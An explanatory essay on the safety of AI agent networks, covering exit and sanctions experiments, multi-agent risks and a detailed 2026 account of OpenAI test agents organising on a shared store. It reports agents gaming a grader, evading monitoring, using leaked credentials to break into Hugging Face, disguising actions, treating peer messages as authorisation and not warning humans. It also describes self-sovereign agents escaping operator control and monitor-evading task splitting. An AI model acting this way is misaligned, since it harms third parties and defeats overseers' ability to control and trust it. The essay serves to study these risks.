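Suppose membership of the food network brings one haulier 2,000 euros a month, and following the rules costs it 600 euros in delays and staff time. If it left, it could earn 1,100 euros a month from customers who don't care whether it is a member. Staying is worth 1,400 euros, so it stays. Then the altered freight-price program leaks customers' orders, and the other members decide that every new tool must wait two days for an inspection. If this raises the haulier's costs to 1,000 euros, staying is worth only 1,000 euros, which is less than it could earn by leaving. The network therefore can't hold this haulier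 to rules that cost it more than 900 euros a month, however much harm they would prevent.

An inspection rule is most burdensome for members that install many new tools, and these members also create most of the risk. Their departure may benefit the others, who can make inspection a condition of doing business and stop worrying about careless partners. But a haulier that leaves still holds its customers' data, and it can now install whatever it likes. Over time, careful operators might gather in strict networks and careless ones in lax networks. This would make members of the strict networks safer, but it would not protect people whose data or money is in the hands of a lax network.

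A member can weaken a rule just by threatening to leave. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach) treats leaving as a costly decision that an organisation's leaders can prevent by changing their policy. Taking part in setting policy is also costly, but it gives members a share of what the organisation saves by keeping them. If one haulier carries half the network's deliveries, the other members may accept the two-hour inspection it wants rather than lose it. A haulier with a single lorry could make the same threat and get nothing.

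The network could instead make leaving harder, for example by requiring a long notice period or a deposit that members lose when they go. Members would then gain less by leaving, so they would put up with stricter rules, but also with worse leaders. A long notice period gives a leader more time to exploit a member, and a deposit keeps some victims from leaving at all, so both reduce how large a group the right to leave can keep safe.

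It would be better to let members move freely between groups but put the rules that protect outsiders into the common minimum, which applies in every group. An agent could then leave a bad leader and still be subject to tool inspections. If a member left the network altogether, only an outside authority could still enforce the rules against it. A member that stays might also break a rule in secret if it expects not to be caught.

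### People who chose penalties

In an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006, a group that punished people drew members away from one that didn't. The reverse might be expected if members weigh the burden of rules against life outside. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment in detail.

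Eighty-four people played in groups of twelve for thirty rounds. In each round, everyone first joined one of two communities, then received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into the community's common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among everyone in that community, whether or not they had contributed. With twelve people in a community, each token contributed returned only 0.13 tokens to the person who gave it, so each person was better off keeping their tokens. In one of the communities, members could then spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. Everyone received another 20 tokens for this stage, which people in the other community kept. If nobody spent tokens on rewards or penalties, each person ended the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

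At first, only 37 per cent of people chose the community with penalties, and they earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the community without penalties. By the last round, 93 per cent had joined the community with penalties. They contributed an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens, while the few people left in the other community contributed nothing.

A small minority of participants, at least 15.5 per cent, made this possible by contributing a lot themselves and paying to punish people who did not. Punishing was expensive at first, but free-riders soon found that it was better to contribute, which left less and less to punish. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with penalties earned more than free-riders in the community without them. Most newcomers also began punishing at once, although they could have saved their tokens by leaving it to others.

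Members had more reason to stay. Membership of the stricter community had become more valuable, and life outside had become worse because the people free-riders had lived off were moving away.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all the criteria they had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants ended in the community with penalties, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than the others. The early reluctance to join did not reappear in any city, and in Valencia and Zurich most people chose the community with penalties from the start. The main finding therefore seems robust, at least for European participants and for these costs and penalties.

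Gürerk's thesis reports two further experiments. In one, a community that could only punish did as well as one that could also reward. When a community could only reward, contributions started fairly high and then fell to low levels. Members mostly rewarded people who already contributed, and a reward has to be paid every time, whereas a threat of punishment costs nothing while everyone complies. In the other experiment, participants first saw how the community with penalties had done in earlier sessions, and they were less reluctant to join it and wasted less on punishment. A strict network might likewise attract members by publishing what its members earn and how rarely they pay a penalty.

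But in these experiments, people who rejected penalties ended up with other free-riders and nobody to exploit. A haulier that leaves the food network can trade with everyone outside it, including customers who have never heard of the network's rules, so its position need not get worse as others join. Free-riders in the laboratory also couldn't take the other community's tokens, while an agent that leaves a network may still be able to attack its former partners.

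### The same choice for language models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models nearly the same game, with seven agents and fifteen rounds. The agents could not talk to each other and saw new labels for the other players every round, so none could build a reputation. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

Five of the nine versions tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the table, contributions are out of 20 tokens, and free-riders are agents that gave five or fewer. Earnings are per round, on the same scale as in the human experiment, where agents earn 40 if nobody contributes and 52 is the most they can all earn at once.

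| Model | Chose penalties | Average contribution | Free-riders | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28% | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 48% | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 43% | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
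| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 70% | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

Three of the four ordinary models moved almost entirely to the group with penalties, as people had done. The reasoning models contributed less, and most of them avoided penalties more often. Agents running on o1-mini gradually stopped contributing. One had chosen the group without penalties and correctly explained that cooperation could not be enforced there, so giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

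Joining the stricter group did not guarantee cooperation. With medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always chose the group with penalties but kept contributing around 10 tokens. With high effort, it earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed. More effort also didn't steadily make o3-mini less willing to join, since the share choosing penalties rose from 43 to 100 per cent and then fell to 70 per cent.

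Every model preferred rewards to punishment. People gave 1.66 penalties for each reward, while the models gave between zero and 0.88. Among the ordinary models, cooperation lasted fifteen rounds with hardly any penalties, but Gürerk's results for people suggest caution about relying on rewards for longer than that. A network whose members rarely punish may look peaceful until it admits a member that exploits their leniency.

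These results don't predict how current agents would behave. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games in early 2025, before much stronger models appeared, and tested o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each. Llama and o1-mini behaved largely the same when the researchers changed the rules and the wording of the prompt, but these variations did not reproduce a real network, where operators give their agents goals and agents can negotiate. The experiment does show that an institution that attracts people may not attract every kind of agent, so a network would have to test its rules on the models its members use.

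### Agents that could live outside

When an operator withdraws its agent from the food network, the network's rules no longer apply, but the operator can still switch the agent off. The operator would lose that control if the agent could leave it too. An essay on the AI policy blog Hyperdimensional discusses "self-sovereign" agents, a term from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. Such an agent decides for itself what to do, pays for its own computing, moves between computing providers, and adapts its behaviour and tools as conditions change. To move, it has to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

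The essay contrasts these agents with the ones that escaped an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. No human had approved the attack, but the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could still have cut the power. The agents did not try to copy themselves or find computing power elsewhere, though the essay's author thinks today's leading systems may already be able to do so. He also reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents.

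For such an agent, the value of living outside the network is its income minus the cost of computing. If computing costs 900 euros a month and online odd jobs bring in 700, the agent cannot survive alone and has good reason to accept the rules of a network that finds it better work. Hyperdimensional expects competition among agents to push pay for odd jobs down to about subsistence level. But fraud or blackmail might bring in 3,000 euros a month, leaving 2,100 after computing. A network would then have to offer at least that much, after the cost of its rules, to keep the agent.

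The essay therefore argues against banning all self-sovereign agents, since a ban would shut even the harmless ones out of lawful work and push them towards crime. It proposes giving every agent a lasting identifier, tied to a responsible person where there is one. Businesses could then refuse to deal with agents that commit crimes, and authorities could freeze those agents' assets, while law-abiding agents could keep trading. These measures would make life outside a network less valuable for an agent that broke the rules, which no network can do alone.

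For this to work, computing providers and other businesses everywhere would have to check identities, because a criminal agent needs only one provider that will take its money without checking. The essay also suggests that authorities might blacklist all self-sovereign agents that run on the same model if enough of them commit crimes. This would give agents that do AI research a reason to make their successors behave well. But it would weaken each agent's own incentive to behave well, because an agent could lose access to lawful work for crimes committed by others running on the same model.

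Hyperdimensional calls the arrival of self-sovereign agents inevitable, mainly because the abilities they need are also commercially useful. It is therefore plausible that some will exist, but the essay leaves open whether they could earn enough to become numerous. A network can affect this by deciding how much its members may keep. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own property so that they have something to lose from conflict, but an agent with savings can also rent computing and leave its operator. The network could hold back part of each agent's earnings until some time after the agent leaves, but then members with a bad leader would have to risk their savings to get away.

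## Do local safety rules add up to a safe network?

The food network could do harm that no group would have allowed, even if nobody leaves and all thirty agents follow their own group's rules. Each rule governs one agent or one group, but harm can come from what several of them do together.

Many safety properties don't carry over from individual agents to groups, as Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation. One of his examples is corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown by humans. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each be corrigible while the group is not. This could happen if every agent stops when told to but first hands its unfinished work to another agent, so that switching them off one at a time never stops the work.

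Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough to show that the network is safe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across a network. Power grids have the same problem. The lines most likely to bring down a grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded, so an engineer can't find them by inspecting one line at a time.

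### Harmless parts of a harmful task

In the buying group, a person must approve any order above 5,000 euros. Suppose a fraudster sets up a fake fruit wholesaler and offers cheap strawberries to six of the group's agents, and each agent orders 4,000 euros' worth. All six orders comply with the rule, so no person checks them, and the members have spent 24,000 euros on fruit that doesn't exist. A single order for that amount would have needed a person's approval.

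A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used the same principle in a cyber espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and other Claude agents then carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch this, although all the agents ran on one company's model. In the food network, the six strawberry orders might be in the logs of six different organisations, so connecting them would be even harder.

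Anderson also cites a study by Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent's actions separately fails against attacks of this kind. As far as he knows, all current methods monitor agents this way. A developer can have its model refuse every request in the most dangerous subjects, but this leaves other subjects open. It also does little about models that anyone can download and run, whose only safeguard is their own refusals.

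The agents could also coordinate without human direction. Schroeder de Witt (2025) warns in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that they might hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, like the remark about clouds that revealed bad news about Microsoft.

The buying group could close the strawberry loophole by adding up its members' orders. If a person had to approve any order that took the group's weekly spending with one supplier above 5,000 euros, the second order would already need approval. But the members are partly competitors and may not want to reveal what they buy, and a fraudster with six company names would still avoid the check.

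### Errors and instructions that spread

Mistakes can build up as agents pass information along. Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles and had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite them repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions using the new version. It got about 96 per cent right at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

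That is an average loss of about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. If every rewrite had to preserve nine-tenths of the facts, a typical rewrite would have passed at every step, but the last version would still have been badly wrong. Newer models probably lose less per step, but small losses compound over a long enough chain.

Malicious instructions can also spread, and not necessarily weaken as they do. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2024) put a single manipulated image into a network of up to a million agents. The image made an agent ignore its safety training and pass the image on in routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of affected agents doubled each round, for example, it would take five rounds to reach thirty agents and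 twenty to reach a million. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that plain-text instructions can copy themselves from agent to agent in a similar way.

An outbreak dies out if each affected agent passes the instruction to fewer than one other agent, on average, before someone cleans it up. Suppose the transport and buying groups each test their own agents and find an average of 0.8. One affected agent then leads to about five in total (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), so each group can reasonably call itself safe. But if each affected agent also passes the instruction to an average of 0.4 agents in the other group, the average rises to 1.2. The outbreak can then keep growing until few agents are left to affect, even though both groups passed their own tests.

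The tool store can spread harm between groups that never deal with each other. Transport and buying agents could both download the altered freight-price program without exchanging a message. The accounts group's ban on outside tools keeps the program out, but if the program also inflates freight prices, the accounts agents will still pay the inflated bills.

It is unclear how serious the danger is now. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk currently easy to mitigate. He adds that this finding might partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in practice. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied how one agent influences another through subliminal associations. Anderson expects these to be much harder to filter out, because the text carrying them need not contain anything suspicious.

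### Checks that fail together

The members could defend themselves by having several agents check each new tool. Combining judgments can work very well. In an interview, *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List describes a study of multiple-choice exams by his colleague Nicholas Miller. Miller imagined a student who always gave the most common answer in the class, and this student did much better than the average real student. List explains the result with Condorcet's jury theorem, which in its basic form shows that a majority gets more reliable as a group grows, as long as each person is right more often than not and their errors are independent.

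Independence is the difficult condition for agents to meet. Suppose three organisations each run a checking agent that misses 10 per cent of harmful tools, and any one of the agents can block a tool. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 per cent of harmful tools (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if the agents run on the same model with similar instructions, they will tend to miss the same tools, and all three may miss close to 10 per cent.

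Even a small overlap in the agents' judgements lets many more harmful tools through. If the three agents always reach the same verdict on a tenth of harmful tools and judge the rest independently, they miss about 1.1 per cent of all harmful tools, eleven times as many as with fully independent checks. An attacker could do better still by testing altered versions of a program on the same model the agents use until one passed. That version would probably pass all three checks.

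Using models from different companies helps, but it may not make the checks fully independent. Hammond and colleagues explain that few companies can afford to train leading models, so many agents are likely to run on a small number of them. The models also learn from overlapping data, and developers may increasingly train them on text that other models wrote. Different models can therefore miss some of the same problems.

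Anderson worries about agents that behave well in most situations but badly in a particular one. If one copy of a model goes wrong in that situation, other copies facing it are likely to go wrong too, without any plan or communication. He considers this less dangerous than deliberate coordination, but thinks AI companies still underestimate it. He recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. He says monitors usually run on a different model already, but not usually on one from a different family.

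### Habits nobody chose

Agents can also develop rules that no group wrote. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its own last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

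With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. For three of the models, this happened within about fifteen rounds. Groups of 200 and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no measurable preference. Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first interaction, not statistically different from an even split. They were still balanced in the second interaction, but by the third they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. Choosing M then produced more matches, which led more agents to choose it.

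The bias came from how agents responded to their experience. After a match, they nearly always kept their letter, and after one mismatch they nearly always switched. After two mismatches, they treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the same history but with the letters swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Baronchelli, one of the researchers, concludes in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that someone could inspect every agent and still miss the preference that ends up governing the group.

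Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone depended on the model and on which letter the group had settled on, ranging from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to a majority of 67 per cent. Some groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

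Choosing letters is very different from trading food, and the experiments used older models, paired agents at random and never mixed models within a group. But the food network's agents also have to settle many details that no rule covers, such as how to describe a chilled delivery that arrives slightly warm. They might settle on "standard" because it gets invoices paid without questions, and then nobody reading the records would know that the food had been warm.

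Three agents from one operator make up 10 per cent of the network. That is above the lowest threshold in the experiments and well below the highest, so it is hard to predict whether they could change this convention by always writing down the temperature. They might also be able to introduce a bad convention, and an operator that used identity flooding would have many more than three agents.

Conventions can also form around prices, as with the hauliers' freight rates. Baronchelli cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which this happened with simple learning algorithms. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small, harmless-looking changes in the instructions affected how far prices rose. Baronchelli argues that nobody authorised the terms that came to prevail across the agents, even though someone had authorised each agent to make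 its own deals.

### Can a network have goals that no member has?

If hauliers' agents keep freight rates high even though no haulier asked them to, it may seem natural to say that the network itself has this goal. List has argued for years that some groups, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. A group qualifies if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. A crowd moving through a square does not qualify, even if it moves in patterns that no individual planned.

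The food network arguably meets two of these conditions. Its reputation record represents which traders are reliable, and its agents can act on it by placing orders and booking lorries. It is harder to tell whether the network has a goal. One possible test is to disturb a result and see whether the network restores it. Suppose one haulier's agent cuts its rate. If the others respond in ways that make it raise the rate again, high freight rates look more like a goal. If rates are high only because nobody has changed them, the network is more like the crowd.

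A group can act in an organised way without a leader. In *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), Baronchelli writes that a shared message board was enough for agents to pool their discoveries, although none had a complete picture of the operation. He sees this as a new capacity for organised action, not a sign of consciousness. The food network's reputation record could work in the same way, since one agent's report changes how all the others behave.

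Competition could also push a network towards a result that few of its members want. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and come home with a catch. The ninety have earned nothing, so fewer of them may turn back next time. Bariach and Law fear that well-behaved agents will be at a similar disadvantage against agents with different values. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even when each agent has been aligned separately.

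In the food network, a haulier's agent that skips temperature checks might deliver sooner, get better reports and win more bookings. Other operators would copy its settings. A year later, most of the network might be skipping the checks, although no operator had wanted warm food.

How well agents keep cooperating under competitive pressure can depend on the model they run on. Hammond and colleagues summarise an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which agents played a repeated cooperation game over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups running on Claude kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60 per cent. These models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence of how their successors would behave.

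If nobody chose the harm, it may also be impossible to hold any one person responsible. List calls this a responsibility gap. The law partly closes it for companies by making the company itself liable, so a court can order it to pay compensation even if no employee is to blame. List is less sure how this would work for AI systems. The food network owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless unless its members had already paid into a common fund.

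### When local rules work better

A single rulebook for all thirty agents would create other problems. If hauliers regularly carried loads worth more than 5,000 euros, the buying group's limit might force their staff to approve hundreds of bookings a day, and the staff would soon stop reading them. Hauliers know which bookings are unusual, and the accounts group knows best which data must stay private.

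Differences between groups can also protect the network. Suppose any given agent program has a 10 per cent chance of having a serious flaw. The ten organisations could all use the same program, or each could use a different one whose flaws are unrelated to the others'.

| | Same program | Ten different programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of organisations affected | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 10% | 65% |
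| Chance that all ten are affected | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Variety makes small failures more common and a total failure extremely unlikely, but it doesn't reduce the average number of organisations affected. It helps with deliveries, because if the hauliers' programs fail one at a time, the other hauliers can take over. But if all ten organisations hold a copy of the same customer list, a thief needs only one flawed program, so variety makes the theft more likely. The three checks on new tools benefit from variety because a harmful tool gets in only if all of them fail.

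Separation works best against instructions that spread through messages. With the figures above, cutting contact between the buying and transport groups by more than half would bring the average number of new cases below one. According to the Russian news article *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers have proposed dividing networks of agents into isolated segments, automatically stopping suspicious interactions, and watching for sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do together. They acknowledge that the systems for identifying and auditing agents don't yet exist on the necessary scale, and that monitoring every interaction might cost too much.

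Keeping the groups apart doesn't protect them if they all download the same altered program from the tool store. Staggering installation would help more. If buying agents waited two weeks before using a tool that transport agents already had, problems in the transport group could serve as a warning. The common minimum already requires operators to tell one another about incidents, but the delay would help only if someone in the transport group noticed the problem within those two weeks. A program that quietly copied orders could easily go unnoticed for longer.

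Local rules are therefore enough for harm that stays within one group and that people there can see, such as a single oversized order. The common minimum has to cover whatever the groups share or produce only in combination. In the food network, it could require a waiting period before a new tool spreads from one group to another, and checks by models from different families. It could also have someone all members trust add up the orders to each supplier without showing competitors one another's figures. Each group could still set stricter rules.

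The members would also need to test the agents together. Few AI companies do much of this testing. Anderson found only two examples in the safety documents that developers publish with their models: a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. For large networks, Hammond and colleagues suggest using smaller, cheaper models as stand-ins, although it is hard to make such a simulation both realistic and simple enough to analyse. The ten organisations have only thirty agents, so they could probably afford to run copies of the real ones through a week of simulated trade, with a few altered tools and fake suppliers. But agents that learn from experience may behave differently after a month than after a week, and the results could be outdated as soon as one agent installed a new tool.

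## What have AI agents done when they organised themselves?

In 2026, several groups of agents organised themselves without rules designed by people, and some left detailed records. The best documented group formed at OpenAI in July, when about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board during a test. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

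Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which comes with a longer technical report, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. Statements about what an agent believed or wanted come from this text.

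### A message board in a software store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag, and its instructions allow it to use only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

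Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. One noticed that the internal store from which agents download software also let it leave short messages, and it left one asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Like the food network's tool store, the software store was shared infrastructure for agents' ordinary work, and nobody had intended it as a meeting place.

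The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and expected a grader to check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they spent much of their effort on fooling this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags at once, and the whole operation, including the attack, did not raise their scores.

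### Who assigned the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. Although nobody had appointed a leader, the newcomer listed several ways to deceive the grader and assigned agents to each.

On 9 July, one coordinating agent sent about a fifth of all the assignments on the board, by METR's estimate. Two days later its share fell to about 5 per cent, because it was less active and other coordinators had emerged. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. No agent had formal power over another, and the coordinators' influence seems to have come from what they knew and how long they could keep running.

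The agents also developed signals for managing what they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to end an activity. Each important file or project also had an "owner". In one case, a file disappeared from the store and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was allowed to write there. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

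These signals worked only when other agents respected them. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that a peer was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

Impersonation became a problem too. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, which lets others check that two messages come from the same sender. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages in total. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. The scheme also did not protect against identity flooding, because each agent vouched only for itself and could have created as many keys as it liked.

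These agents took less than five days to develop rules about ownership, objections and identity. This suggests that agents could run a network's day-to-day affairs, but every one of these rules helped them cheat.

### Agents that gave up their own task

Some questions about the grader were hard to answer without risking failure. Agents stopped running once they had submitted their work, so none could watch its own grading. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when the grader ran. An agent that did this could fail its task if the program malfunctioned, and only other agents would benefit if it worked. Several agents tried it anyway, and a few of the programs reported back.

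In even riskier experiments, agents volunteered to take down the program they needed for their own task, to see whether a modified version would replace it. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left. One volunteer got permission only on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours, until a fellow agent urged it to keep its word because the result would save hundreds of others. Its reasoning suggests that it gave in, though METR did not confirm this.

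The volunteers often sacrificed less than it appears, because many believed they had already seen their flag in a way the grader would punish and expected to fail anyway. The agent that had proposed the reporting program removed its own copy minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. Still, METR noticed no agents that took the others' work while steering effort towards their own task.

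In the laboratory games, by contrast, several reasoning models kept their tokens and benefited from what other players contributed. The OpenAI agents faced the same problem, mostly ran on the same model, and lost little by sharing information. Their cooperation may therefore be a poor guide to how members with competing interests would behave. It does show that strong cooperation within a group is not evidence that the group is safe.

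### Joining the attack

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used the credentials to break into the company's systems. They eventually ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data. They mainly hoped to find records or code that would reveal how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 said one reason was to get information about the grader or access to it, 25 had a direct assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail.

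The figure of 700 out of 1,200 does not show that many agents refused, because not all 1,200 were running at the time. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent accepted this message as authorisation in place of permission from a human.

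Yet the agents respected some limits. One considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The group was breaking into a company's servers at the time. An outsider who saw only the exchange about the email might have thought the group's internal controls were working well.

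Some agents refused to take part in the attack and left the board, which Hirschman would call exit. Their departure did not protect Hugging Face, which was not a member and did not know the group existed. The dissenters could have protected it only by objecting successfully or by telling someone outside.

### No warning, and a slow response

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

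If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1-in-400 chance of warning somebody, there would have been a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. But nearly all ran on the same model and faced similar situations, so they were likely to fail together, as tool checkers that share a model are. A network that relied on its members to report one another could have the same problem.

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before the attack, as its technical report sets out.

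| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using the software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down the store | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
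| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of the store's credentials | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, and about eight weeks from the first signs of the board, to connect the attack with its own agents. By then the attack was over. Many of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest the next day.

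OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents were open about their plans, but OpenAI is judging its own monitoring in hindsight, after improving it with this incident in mind.

OpenAI owned all of these agents, could read their logs, and could stop them all. It acted quickly after the alert on 19 July, and by 25 July it had ended all use of the research model. In the food network, the same evidence would be spread across the logs of ten organisations, and ten operators would have to agree to stop. OpenAI missed the signs for weeks despite having complete control, so the members of a voluntary network should not expect to notice them sooner just because more people are watching.

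Erasing the board did not solve the problem either. The agents had a new one within days, because they tended to look for such channels wherever they ran. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. It thinks the habit came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model also found material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to regain administrator access. Expelling a member from a network likewise does not remove what it has taught the others or left in shared infrastructure.

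### How reliable the account is

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so no human could read them all in six days. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysts made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data when making a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one analyst failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

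METR warns that Sol may have made the agents look more coordinated or more innocent than they were, and cannot rule out that Sol lied. The agents had also falsified some of their own records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent disguised some of its actions, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, though METR says it noted any omission important to its conclusions. The two organisations agreed on seven questions. Six closely match questions METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

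Some findings are much better supported than others. The messages still exist and can be counted, and Hugging Face's own investigation had found the same credentials and one of OpenAI's server addresses. The claims about the agents' motives, and the conclusion that none tried to warn a human, depend far more on Sol's reading of the transcripts.

### A public wiki as a noticeboard

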